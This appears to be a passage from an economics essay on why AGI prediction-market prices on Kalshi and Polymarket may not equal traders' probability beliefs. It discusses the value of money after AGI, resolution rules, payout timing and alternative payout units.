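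The movements around model releases would barely change a contract's price. A fall of 0.1 points in the ten-year yield raises the bond's price by about 1%. If a higher k caused that whole rise, a trader who thinks YES is 40% likely would pay 40.6 cents for it instead of 40. Thirty such falls would raise the price to about 56 cents if nothing offset them, but other news did, and Björkegren's open models may have too.

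Bond yields also show only the average k across the futures with AGI. If half of those futures bring abundance with a k of 0.1 and the other half bring hardship with a k of 1.9, the average is 1 and yields don't move, even if investors expect AGI to change their lives completely.

The people who trade AGI contracts may differ from the people who set bond prices. A few software engineers who expect to be rich after AGI could keep the price of YES low on a small exchange, but they would borrow far too little to affect US Treasury prices. An unemployed bookkeeper's need for insurance wouldn't affect Treasury prices either.

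## How the possibilities combine in one market price

Few people are sure which kind of world AGI would bring. A trader might expect mass job loss, hope for abundance, and also worry that the exchange will never pay. To price a contract for someone like this, we replace k in the odds formula with its average over the AGI worlds, counting each world by its probability given that AGI arrives:

k = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + w₃k₃ + …

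Here w₁ is the chance of the first world if AGI happens, and k₁ is the value of k in that world. The values of k can be averaged because a YES contract pays the same dollar in every AGI world, but that dollar matters a lot to the buyer in some worlds and hardly at all in others.

Two traders might both put the probability of AGI at 40% but disagree about what would follow. The weights and k values in this table are invented.

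| World after AGI | k | Pessimist's weight | Optimist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared abundance | 0.1 | 30% | 60% |
| Job loss with secure property | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Void claims | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| **Average k** | | **1.03** | **0.46** |
| **YES price** | | **41 cents** | **23 cents** |

The pessimist would pay 41 cents, which almost exactly matches the probability they believe in, but only because the errors from the different possibilities happen to cancel. They would pay 6 cents if they were sure of abundance, 57 cents if they were sure of job loss, and nothing if they were sure that claims would be void.

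Averaging those three prices instead would give 30 cents, which is too low. A contract's price can never exceed a dollar, however large k gets, so the average gives too little weight to the worlds where money matters most.

Those worlds can dominate the average even when they are unlikely, because k can't go below zero but has no upper limit. Suppose a trader with curvature 2 thinks AGI has a 90% chance of making them ten times richer, with a k of 0.01, and a 10% chance of leaving them in the bookkeeper's position, with a k of 17. Their average k is 1.7, and they would pay 53 cents for YES even though they are fairly confident they'll never need the money. A 6% chance of hardship would be enough to raise their price to 40 cents. With curvature 1, it would take a 22% chance. So an AGI contract won't necessarily be cheap even if most traders expect abundance.

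It also matters which worlds the payment failures happen in. Suppose a trader thinks abundance and job loss are equally likely after AGI, with the same k values as in the table, and that claims have a 40% chance of being void. If failures are equally common in both worlds, YES is worth 30 cents. If they all happen alongside job loss, perhaps because a government that no longer needs workers also stops honouring their claims, YES is worth 14 cents. If they all happen alongside abundance, it is worth 40 cents, because people there have little need for the money.

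### Worlds where dollars stop counting

Finance theory normally assumes that the stochastic discount factor, the weight that market prices give to a dollar in each future, is always positive. If it were zero in some future, a claim on that future would be free, and it would look like a bargain because it might pay. Andrews and Farboodi allow the discount factor to be zero in futures with extinction or limitless consumption.

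An asset's price equals the chance that dollars will still have value when it pays, multiplied by its average weighted payoff in the futures where they do. Two assets that pay on the same date share this chance, so it cancels when we divide one price by the other. The ratio therefore depends only on what people believe about the futures where dollars have value.

The price of YES is a ratio of this kind. One YES and one NO together always pay $1, so the price of YES is the value of a dollar paid only if AGI arrives, divided by the value of a dollar paid either way.

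Imagine 100 equally likely futures, 40 of them with AGI. In 20 of those 40, dollars are useless, and in all the other futures a dollar is worth the same, so k is 1. Cross out the 20 useless futures. That leaves 80, of which 20 have AGI, so YES costs 25 cents. In general, if z is the chance that dollars are useless given AGI,

p = π(1 − z) / (1 − πz).

This price is the probability of AGI given that dollars still count. That is useful for someone planning a pension, who can ignore the futures where a pension does no good, but much less useful for estimating how likely AGI is. A trader who thinks 70 of the 100 futures have AGI, and that dollars are useless in 60 of those 70, would also pay 25 cents.

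The remaining futures still need weighting if k isn't 1. If k were 2 in the 20 AGI futures where dollars count, YES would cost 40 cents, the same as the undistorted price.

In Andrews and Farboodi's model, extinction and limitless consumption have the same effect on prices, because after either one, what people own no longer affects their well-being. A low price for YES therefore doesn't show whether traders hope for abundance or fear extinction. If a lesser catastrophe leaves people alive but poor, however, and their bonds still pay, each payment is worth more to them than before.

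Traders may fear that dollars will be useless after AGI, or that the exchange will fail and void their claims. Both fears lower the price of YES, but only the first also lowers the price of government bonds. If an exchange fails, its customers may still badly want dollars, and their government bonds may still pay.

Andrews and Farboodi used their result to check why bond yields fell around AI model releases. They compared the prices of ordinary Treasury bonds with those of inflation-protected ones that pay on the same date. If investors had changed their minds only about whether dollars would matter at all, the ratio of the ordinary bond's price to the protected bond's should have stayed the same. It rose for bonds maturing in about nine years or more, so something else must have contributed, possibly lower expected inflation.

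The same check wouldn't work for an AGI contract, because dollars are useless mostly in futures with AGI. If traders came to think that dollars were useless in 30 of the 40 AGI futures instead of 20, the price would fall from 25 cents to 14, even though everyone still thought AGI was 40% likely.

### Why people who agree about AGI still trade

The bookkeeper and the landlord both put the chance of AGI at 40%. With curvature 1, the bookkeeper would pay up to 74 cents for YES, and the landlord would sell it for anything above 12 cents. Any price in between leaves both better off, so this range alone doesn't determine where the price settles.

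Let N be what a person consumes without AGI and A what they consume with it. With curvature 1, the number of YES contracts they want to hold is

π × N / p − (1 − π) × A / (1 − p),

where a negative number means that they want NO. If N and A are equal, this is the formula Wolfers and Zitzewitz used for traders whose wealth doesn't otherwise depend on the event.

If the bookkeeper and the landlord can trade as much as they like for one year, the price settles at 16 cents. The bookkeeper buys about 114,000 YES contracts for $18,600. The table shows each person's consumption that year.

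| | Without AGI, before trading | With AGI, before trading | Without AGI, after trading | With AGI, after trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | $50,000 | $12,000 | $31,400 | $107,200 |
| Landlord | $100,000 | $500,000 | $118,600 | $404,800 |

After the trade, both would consume 3.4 times as much with AGI as without it, so both have a k of 0.29 and neither wants to trade any more. The market's k is the total consumption without AGI, $150,000, divided by the total with it, $512,000. Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model assumes that everyone has already made all the trades of this kind that they want, so it can treat the whole economy as one imaginary person who consumes the total.

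If a hundred identical bookkeepers traded with the one landlord, total consumption would be $5.1 million without AGI and $1.7 million with it. The market's k would be 3, and YES would cost 67 cents.

These prices assume that people can bet large parts of their income. The next table shows what happens when one side can't, or won't.

| Who trades | YES price |
|---|---|
| One bookkeeper and one landlord, without limits | 16 cents |
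| A hundred bookkeepers and one landlord, without limits | 67 cents |
| One of each, but the bookkeeper can spend only $1,000 | 12 cents |
| One of each, but the landlord will risk only $1,000 | 71 cents |

All 101 of these people believe the same thing about AGI. The price stays close to what the landlord will accept if the bookkeeper runs out of money, but it rises close to what the bookkeeper will pay if the landlord loses interest in trading.

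Both limits are realistic. Many people who fear losing their jobs have little to bet, and many rich people won't bother with an exchange where they can earn only a few hundred dollars. In Chen's model of AI shares, which is an extreme case, the owners of private AI companies take no part in setting the price of public shares, so households that AI would make poorer set it alone. If these households could buy protection from the owners, they would, and the extra price of AI shares would mostly disappear. Owners could sell them that protection through an AGI contract, if enough owners took the NO side.

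A trader's influence on the price depends on their risk aversion as well as their wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that less risk-averse traders bet more when a price looks wrong to them. If traders' k values are fairly close together, each trader's influence is roughly proportional to their wealth divided by their curvature. Suppose two equally rich traders both believe the probability is 40%, but one has a k of 0.8 and the other has a k of 1.25. If they have the same curvature, the price is about 40 cents. If the trader with the lower k has curvature 4 and the other has curvature 1, the price is about 43 cents.

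### Who trades AGI contracts?

There seems to be no published study of who trades AGI contracts, but there is good evidence about the exchanges that list them.

On both Polymarket and Kalshi, a small minority does most of the trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) analysed 1.14 billion trades on Polymarket and found that 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. Wallets don't correspond one-to-one with people, though, and heavy traders aren't necessarily rich.

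*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) has better data on who the traders are, because it uses anonymised records that Kalshi provided from its 2024 election markets. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. They were unusually common in New York, San Francisco, Chicago and northern Virginia. The 0.2% of users who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume.

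If AGI contracts attract a similar crowd, it's hard to guess whether k is high or low. A 25-year-old with no savings has decades of wages to lose, which suggests a high k, but one in San Francisco with shares in an AI company might have a very low k.

Crane and Strumpf found that the crowd's makeup did little harm to election prices. People with more than 100 trades made up 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to their age, their sex or the politics of their home area. Kalshi's prices were also more accurate than every poll-based forecast in the comparison, both in the national race and in the battleground states. This is because people who bet on the candidate they like tend to lose money, while those who ignore their own preferences make a profit and do most of the trading.

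I don't think this reassurance carries over to AGI. Someone who overrates their favourite candidate is making a mistake, and losses may teach them to stop. Someone with a k of 0.2 who believes AGI is 40% likely and buys NO at 75 cents also loses 15 cents per contract on average, but this isn't a mistake, because the bet pays out in the future where they need the money. Traders with a k of 1 could profit from them and push the YES price back towards 40 cents. Nearly everyone in an election market has a k close to 1, but an AGI market may have few such traders. Traders also won't get to bet on the arrival of AGI hundreds of times and learn from the results.

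Many traders may never think about k. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market where people agree on the probability and bet only because they enjoy it. The price in that market equals the shared belief. Many $5 bets on AGI could be like this. On Kalshi's election markets, however, people with 100 trades or fewer accounted for only 7% of the volume, so casual bettors might not set the price.

A single large trader can also affect the price. In 2024 one person used several accounts to build a bet on Donald Trump reportedly worth more than $30 million. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's in the last month of the campaign, though Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the gap this trader caused.

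Some people who bet on AI may work in the industry. The Information reports that a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before the deadline, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, which added to suspicions of inside knowledge. Employees with shares in an AI company probably have a low k, but reliable information can easily outweigh the effect of a low k on what they would pay for YES. An employee with a k of 0.2 who is 95% sure of an AGI announcement would still pay up to 79 cents.

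### When the price moves but the forecast doesn't

Suppose all traders hold the pessimist's views, and YES costs 41 cents. A government then announces a credible plan to share the gains from AI. The traders adopt the optimist's weights, and the price falls to 23 cents. Newspapers might report that the odds of AGI had nearly halved, although every trader still thinks AGI is 40% likely.

Chen's model gives some idea of how large such a move could be. If the government taxes AI owners after a singularity and gives the proceeds to households, minus some waste, the model's equations imply these prices at a 40% belief:

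| Tax on AI owners | Share of proceeds wasted | Household's consumption after a singularity | YES price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% lower | 68 cents |
| 10% | 5% | 12% lower | 52 cents |
| 30% | 15% | 11% higher | 31 cents |

Andrews and Farboodi cite one such proposal, a 2026 op-ed in which Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the public should own half of the big AI companies. If Congress looked likely to pass something like that, the price of YES could fall without any news about AI itself.

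Redistribution has this effect only if the people who would receive the money have more influence on the price than the people who would pay. A tax on the landlord after AGI raises the landlord's k and lowers the bookkeeper's. If both could trade without limits and had curvature 1, the price wouldn't move, because the tax shifts consumption from one to the other without changing the total. Any waste would reduce the total and make YES slightly more expensive. In Chen's model the owners don't trade, so the price reflects the whole effect.

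News can also change what traders believe about AGI without moving the price. Suppose an impressive new model leads the pessimist to raise their probability of AGI from 40% to 50%. They also come to think abundance is more likely, so their average k falls from 1.03 to 0.7. They would still pay 41 cents, so someone watching only the price would see no sign that the new model had changed their beliefs.

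Other prediction markets have this problem too. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which studies Kalshi's contracts on inflation, treats their prices as a combination of information, beliefs, attitudes to risk and the mechanics of trading, including fees and out-of-date quotes. But AGI might have a much larger effect than next month's inflation figure on how much a trader needs a dollar.

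### Why some years are more distorted than others

Subtracting Kalshi's price for one deadline from its price for a later one gave an 18% chance of an OpenAI announcement in 2028 or 2029. The subtraction works only if each price equals the believed probability, and k may well change from one deadline to the next.

An AGI that arrives shortly before the first deadline won't have had time to change much, so k would be close to 1. By a later deadline, AGI might have been around for years, and k could be much lower or much higher depending on what it did in that time. The table shows both cases, using made-up beliefs and assuming that contracts pay at their deadlines.

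| AGI by the end of | Belief | k if abundance spreads | YES price | k if job losses spread | YES price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 1 | 10 cents | 1 | 10 cents |
| 2029 | 25% | 0.7 | 19 cents | 1.5 | 33 cents |
| 2032 | 45% | 0.3 | 20 cents | 3 | 71 cents |

In both cases the trader thinks there's a 20% chance that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2032, but subtracting the prices gives 1% if abundance spreads and 38% if job losses spread. Someone reading the prices might conclude from the 1% that AGI will come by 2029 or not for a long time, or from the 38% that progress is about to speed up enormously, though the trader believes neither.

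The gap between price and belief would vary across deadlines even if k were the same for all of them. With a k of 0.5, a belief of 10% gives a price of 5 cents, 40% gives 25 cents, and 90% gives 82 cents. The gap is largest for beliefs in the middle, so a series of deadlines that runs from unlikely to likely has its biggest errors partway along.

Later deadlines also mean longer waits, which increase the discount that Gebele and Matthes measured. If an exchange pays interest on some contracts and not others, that discount can jump between neighbouring deadlines.

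When contracts pay as soon as AGI arrives, one with a later deadline can't stay cheaper than one with an earlier deadline for long. If AGI came in 2028, the 2029 and 2032 contracts would both pay immediately, and if it came in 2031, only the 2032 contract would pay. If the 2032 contract were cheaper, anyone could buy it, sell the 2029 one and be sure not to lose. Abundance could therefore make prices level off too early as deadlines get later, but it couldn't make them fall. If each contract pays only at its own deadline, later contracts could stay cheaper, because a dollar in 2032 may be worth much less to the winner than a dollar in 2029.

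## The AGI contracts that exist: what triggers payment, when it arrives and in what unit

The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay when a company says it has built AGI, even if the claim is false and the economy hasn't changed.

### What counts as an announcement

Kalshi's series *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays YES if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and Solflare lists OpenAI as the only source for checking the outcome. YES would therefore pay nothing if OpenAI built AGI and kept it secret, but might pay in full if OpenAI exaggerated in a press release.

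A second Kalshi series covers any publicly traded company, and any private company if at least two major news outlets have covered its finances or profile. The series requires an official announcement that explicitly states the company has achieved or developed AGI. "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" doesn't count. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* listed the June 2026 prices as 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

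That lets in a lot of companies, and the prices show it. OpenAI's contract for the same 2030 deadline cost 44 cents in April, compared with 71 cents for any company in June. If k is the same for both contracts, it cancels out of the comparison, and traders put the odds of an announcement by any company at about three times the odds of one by OpenAI. (Two months of AI news may explain part of the difference.)

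The any-company prices also level off, adding 7 points for 2029 and only 2 for 2030. Announcing AGI takes little effort, so if no company has done it by 2030, they probably all have a reason to avoid the word. That explains the leveling off more simply than expected abundance, which could also cause it.

Polymarket's contract on OpenAI resolves primarily on official information from the company, but a consensus of credible reporting can also be used, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades.

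Someone still has to decide whether a statement counts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, explains that a Kalshi staff member does this. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners. This usually works, but voters switched sides several times over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, a much clearer term than "AGI". Traders had bet over $100 million on that question.

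Kalshi also had a dispute over the size of the 2025 Oscars audience. It settled the contract on the first figure published in *The New York Times* and didn't change the settlement when the newspaper published a higher figure the next day. By the same logic, a company's announcement of AGI might trigger payment even if the company retracted it a day later.

Executives can also cause the event on purpose. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet on him saying, and later called this trolling. An AGI announcement would be riskier for a company's reputation, but the any-company contract requires only one chief executive willing to make one.

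Kalshi bans people with important inside information from trading the any-company contract. If the ban works, it keeps out the employees who know most about a coming announcement, so their own k doesn't affect the price.

### How soon the winner gets paid

Under Kalshi's terms for a related AI contract, the contract expires early if the event happens, and Kalshi pays by the next day unless it reviews the outcome. If the AGI contracts work the same way, YES holders collect soon after the announcement, but NO holders wait until the deadline.

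This difference in timing changes the price little by itself. If the announcement comes 18 months before the deadline and interest rates are 4%, a dollar paid early grows to $1.06 by the time NO would have paid. That would raise a 40-cent price to 41 cents, but the interest Kalshi pays on locked-up collateral removes most of that increase.

Early payment matters more because of what the winner can still do with the money. A week after OpenAI announces AGI, the bookkeeper probably still has a job, so k is close to 1.

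k may not be exactly 1, because an announcement can change people's plans before it changes the economy. If the landlord's AI shares doubled that morning and he started spending 30% more, k would be 0.77 with curvature 1, and a landlord who thought YES was 40% likely would have paid 34 cents for it. A worker who cut back for fear of losing a job would have a k above 1. But most people can't borrow against future abundance, and many would dismiss the announcement as marketing, so for them k would probably stay close to 1.

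A contract on explosive growth or full automation would be very different, because it couldn't pay until the economy had changed. The next table compares three triggers for a trader with curvature 2 who gives each event a 40% chance. The changes in consumption are made up, and prices of goods stay the same.

| YES pays when | Consumption if gains are shared | YES price | Consumption if the trader loses out | YES price |
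|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company announces AGI | 2% higher | 39 cents | 2% lower | 41 cents |
| The economy has grown by 30% in one year | 30% higher | 28 cents | 20% lower | 51 cents |
| Machines do nearly all work | 10 times as high | 1 cent | 76% lower | 92 cents |

The trader's view of life after AGI hardly affects the price in the top row, but in the bottom row it affects it more than the trader's belief about whether AGI will happen.

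However, a developer that feared regulation could automate a large part of the economy while avoiding the word "AGI", and announce it only years later. The winner would then be paid after the economy had changed.

### If the last winner gains nothing

A stronger argument is that nobody who expects transformative AI can profit from betting on it. The premise is that transformative AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that extra money is nearly useless.

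If a machine were certain to pay $100 at some unknown date, plus enough interest to make up for the wait, a patient investor would pay about $99 for it today. An investor who wanted the money sooner could sell the machine to another patient investor for about the same price. Because each owner could resell it this way, the machine would hold that price today even if the payout were decades away.

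If the same machine instead paid out the day after transformative AI arrives, whoever owned it that day would get $100 and have no use for the money. A buyer who knew this would pay nothing for the machine the day before, so an owner one day earlier couldn't count on selling it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the machine is worth nothing today even if everyone is sure it will pay. Anyone who still buys it is hoping to resell it to someone who hasn't worked this out.

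People first used this argument against Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's proposal to infer AGI forecasts from interest rates. An investor who expects transformative AI soon could bet on rates rising, but rates would rise only if tens of millions of ordinary people began to save less, and the investor would need that to happen early enough to enjoy the profits. Otherwise the sensible response is to spend more now, but even a billionaire's spending is tiny compared with the world's savings. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of well-off savers more than the judgement of the best-informed investors.

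Critics reply that people have already made a lot of money by betting on AI. Investors who foresaw its progress bought into Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI, and could sell at a profit long before any AGI existed. Their profit depended on other investors becoming more optimistic about AI companies, which can happen even if AGI later kills or expropriates every shareholder.

The critics also think property might survive. A group of governments that wanted to build AGI quickly and safely would need chips and talent, so it would have good reason to make credible promises to repay its suppliers. Some investors also want money for causes that may still need funding after AGI. Investors who take these possibilities seriously tend to prefer AI shares to bets on interest rates because they expect the shares to return more.

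The two sides disagree less than it seems. The argument holds only if extra money is useless in *every* future with transformative AI, meaning k is exactly 0. If money keeps its ordinary value in a tenth of those futures, the last owner of the machine would pay $10 for it, and that value can pass back through the chain to today. With a k of 0.1, a YES contract that a trader thinks is 40% likely to pay is worth 6 cents rather than 40.

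The argument therefore barely applies to the OpenAI and any-company contracts, since their winners can probably spend the money in an ordinary economy. It applies much more strongly to a contract that pays only after full automation. It would apply completely to a contract on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

Traders can also sell a contract before it pays. Someone who buys YES on full automation at 14 cents and sells at 30 cents after good news has a profit to spend before the event. But the price still depends on the next buyer expecting to find the payout useful or hoping to resell the contract.

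### Forecasts that pay no money

If an AGI contract cost less than forecasters with no money at stake thought it should, k might not be the reason.

The Information reported in late 2025 that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. On Manifold, where people bet play money, traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The two figures are compatible because the first covers an announcement by one company in one year, and the second covers the arrival of AGI from any developer over a decade. Manifold traders favoured Google DeepMind to reach AGI first, which would pay nothing on an OpenAI contract.

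The Metaculus question that Andrews and Farboodi used has the same problem. It is about when the first general AI system will appear, and a system could meet its criteria without OpenAI ever calling it AGI.

A closer match is Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, which counted a claim by a top executive such as Sam Altman. A 2025 Polymarket contract required an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative. Even these two could have resolved differently if an executive had made the claim casually in an interview. One Manifold user noted that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, and another replied that this bet only required OpenAI to claim it.

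A gap between a forecast and a market price is weak evidence about k. Suppose forecasters give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in a year and YES costs 13 cents. If both figures were about the same event and traders shared the forecasters' beliefs, k would be 0.6, which would suggest that traders expect to be somewhat richer after AGI.

But if forecasters count any system that meets a technical standard, and OpenAI would announce only 65% of such systems within the year, the chance of an announcement is 13%. This explains the whole gap with k equal to 1.

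Forgone interest can also obscure how expected changes in the value of money affect prices. Someone who thinks an announcement has a 10% chance, and who could earn 4% by keeping the money elsewhere for a year, would pay at most 86.5 cents for NO. In a market full of such people, YES would cost 13.5 cents even though nobody expected AGI to change the value of money.

Thin trading makes the gap even harder to interpret. By June 2026, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI and AGI in 2026 had attracted $78,000 of trading by 504 people, or about $155 each, according to Struct. Only about $9,100 was available to trade against. The 25 most recent listed trades spanned six days and totaled less than $280. YES traded at between 11.5 and 13 cents. A Polymarket contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of June had drawn 40 times as much money.

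The 2025 contract was busier. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* shows that about 1,000 people traded $358,000 on it and that the YES price ended at a tenth of a cent. Even so, a hedge fund that was sure the price was wrong by five cents could have earned little from correcting it.

Play-money prices are no steadier. On Manifold's 2025 question, a single bet of 500 units of play money moved the probability from 23% to 15%. If someone had placed that bet on the day of a comparison with Polymarket, it alone would have changed the estimate of k a lot.

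Unpaid forecasts also suffer, to some extent, from the problem they are supposed to measure. Forecasters who expect AGI to kill everyone won't be alive to benefit from a good score if they are right. They may still report their honest beliefs, since they lose nothing by doing so, but a site that ranks its users gives them a small reason not to.

Long-range questions may stay thinly traded for a while. Astral Codex Ten lists whether today's methods will lead to AGI among the important questions that exchanges neglect, because such questions take years to settle or are hard to judge. When the column appeared, 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume was in sports, where a bet on a football match settles the same evening.

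### Paying in shares or computing time

An exchange could pay winners in shares of a broad index fund instead of money. Traders would buy contracts with fund shares, which the exchange would hold until the contracts resolve, and each winning contract would pay one share.

Holding the stake in shares keeps it invested, so traders give up little by waiting, and shares usually keep up with inflation better than dollars do. But it also makes the payout depend on how AGI affects share values.

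Let s be what a fund share buys if AGI has arrived, divided by what it buys at the same date if AGI hasn't. For a contract that pays in fund shares, the odds implied by the price equal the believed odds multiplied by k × s. The price matches the belief only if s = 1/k, which means that AGI raises what a share buys by the same factor as it lowers the usefulness of an extra unit of consumption.

The next table gives prices for traders who all have a 40% belief and expect goods to cost the same with or without AGI.

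| Trader | k | s | Contract that pays $1 | Contract that pays one fund share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumes 10 times as much, curvature 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 cents | 40% of a share |
| Consumes 10 times as much, curvature 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 cent | 6% of a share |
| Bookkeeper with no job, curvature 1 | 4.2 | 5 | 74 cents | 93% of a share |

Paying in fund shares fully corrects the first trader's price and partly corrects the second's. It makes the bookkeeper's price worse, because someone who badly needs money after AGI will want a payout in shares that have risen fivefold even more than a payout in dollars. Hanson's insurance against robots deliberately pays out this way. It protects workers well, but its price would be a poor guide to how likely robots are to take most jobs.

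**AI shares** would push s further in the same direction. For the price to match the belief of the trader in the middle row, the shares would have to be worth 100 times as much with AGI as without it. The exchange would also have to pick the companies, and the price of a contract that paid in OpenAI shares would partly reflect OpenAI's expected profits, even if a rival built AGI. If a government seized AI companies, the winner could be left with nothing, a risk that payment in dollars avoids.

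A contract could pay in **computing time**, which people may keep finding new uses for after AGI, but its future value is uncertain too. Suppose a contract pays one hour on a particular AI chip. The hour might be worth ten times as much as without AGI if an AI worker running on that chip can do valuable work, or a twentieth as much if AGI makes far better chips abundant. The bookkeeper, who would sell the hour and buy food, would value YES at 97% of an hour in the first case and 12% in the second.

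None of these units protects the holder if the exchange fails or if whoever is in charge stops honouring claims. A fund share is a legal claim, like a dollar in an account, and an hour of computing time is a promise from the data centre's owner.

### Paying before AGI arrives

A trader who expects money to lose its use after AGI would want to be paid earlier, while the economy is still familiar. Contracts on announcements already partly allow this, and contracts on test results or sales of AI chips could do so more fully. But traders in these contracts are betting on early signs of AGI, so anyone using the prices to forecast AGI also has to estimate how often AGI follows those signs.

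Another idea is to pay according to a later market price. Astral Codex Ten suggests something similar for markets on how an election would affect the economy, with a second market that forecasts the first market's price on the day before the vote. For AGI, a one-year contract could pay the price of a long-dated AGI contract at the end of the year. If that price is 25 cents, each one-year contract pays 25 cents, and a new one begins.

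The one-year contract pays the winner in useful money, but it doesn't correct the price. If traders believe AGI has a 40% chance and have a k of 0.5, the long-dated contract costs 25 cents. A trader who expects that price to last will pay about 25 cents for the one-year version, so its price is distorted in the same way. Someone who knows the long-dated price is wrong earns nothing from the one-year contract if that price is just as wrong next year. They could profit if the price moved a little closer to the right value each year, but then they would be betting on how fast other traders learn.

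Paying the believer up front is a better remedy for k. A sceptic gives the believer $100 today, and the believer repays a larger sum in five years only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. No money changes hands after AGI, so it doesn't matter how useful money would be then.

If 4% annual interest just makes up for the wait, the borrower of an ordinary $100 loan would repay $122 after five years. A believer who puts the chance of AGI at 40% sees only a 60% chance of having to repay, so they can promise up to $203 and still break even. A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at 10% would lend the $100 if promised more than $135. Any repayment between $135 and $203 suits both of them, and a market in such loans would settle on one price.

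The risk in such a loan is that the believer may have spent everything by the time it is due. Suppose the borrower and lender both put the chance of AGI at 40%, and the borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting if AGI doesn't arrive. The lender would ask for $225, which someone who ignored the default risk would read as a 46% chance of AGI. Requiring the believer to set aside cash as security would defeat the purpose of the loan, since they couldn't spend that cash before AGI. A house would be better security because the owner can live in it in the meantime.

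### One event in two payout units

An exchange could also list two contracts on the same AGI announcement with the same deadline, one paying in dollars and the other in fund shares. A gap between their prices then couldn't come from different definitions of AGI.

Investors can already buy insurance that pays if a eurozone government defaults on its debt, with premiums and payout in either dollars or euros. Dollar insurance usually costs more, because the euro would probably lose value if a member country defaulted. The economists Augustin, Chernov and Song used this price gap to study how investors link default to a fall in the euro.

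Suppose insurance against a particular default costs 1% of the insured sum each year if it pays in dollars and 0.8% if it pays in euros. The chance of default affects both prices equally, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio of 0.8 means investors expect a euro to be worth about 20% less, on average, after a default. They could expect a 20% fall every time, or an 80% fall in a quarter of cases and no fall in the rest.

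The ratio doesn't measure how likely a default is. It also isn't quite an ordinary expectation of the euro's value, because futures where investors badly need money count for more in both prices. Augustin, Chernov and Song used a model to separate the likelihood of a fall in the euro from the extra payment investors demanded for bearing that risk.

For AGI, dollars replace euros and fund shares replace dollars. If YES costs 25 cents in the dollar contract and half a share in the share contract, the prices imply odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 1, so traders expect a fund share to be worth three times as many dollars with AGI as without it. If they expect the share's value to vary across AGI futures, the threefold figure is an average that gives more weight to the futures where they most need money.

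These two prices fit a belief of 25% with a k of 1 and a belief of 77% with a k of 0.1 equally well, because both the belief and the usefulness of a dollar cancel out of the ratio. The gap measures how AGI would change the value of shares compared with dollars. It would reflect a fear of runaway inflation, which hurts dollars more than shares, or a fear that a government would seize shares and leave bank accounts alone, but not a fear that everyone will be too rich to care about either shares or dollars.

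Listing contracts in a second unit would measure k only if traders valued that unit equally with and without AGI. No share or computing contract is certain to meet that condition, but the up-front loan comes close because the only payment after today is the repayment, which is made only if AGI doesn't arrive. If such loans implied a 40% chance of AGI, and a contract paying $1 if AGI arrived cost 25 cents, k would be 0.5, provided that the same people traded both and lenders were fairly sure of being repaid.

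Comparisons like this also need much more heavily traded markets than exist now. If the prices of a dollar contract and a share contract both moved between 11.5 and 13 cents on the dollar, as Polymarket's contract did in June, the gap between them could make it look as if AGI would raise or lower the value of shares by 15%, even if traders expected no change.
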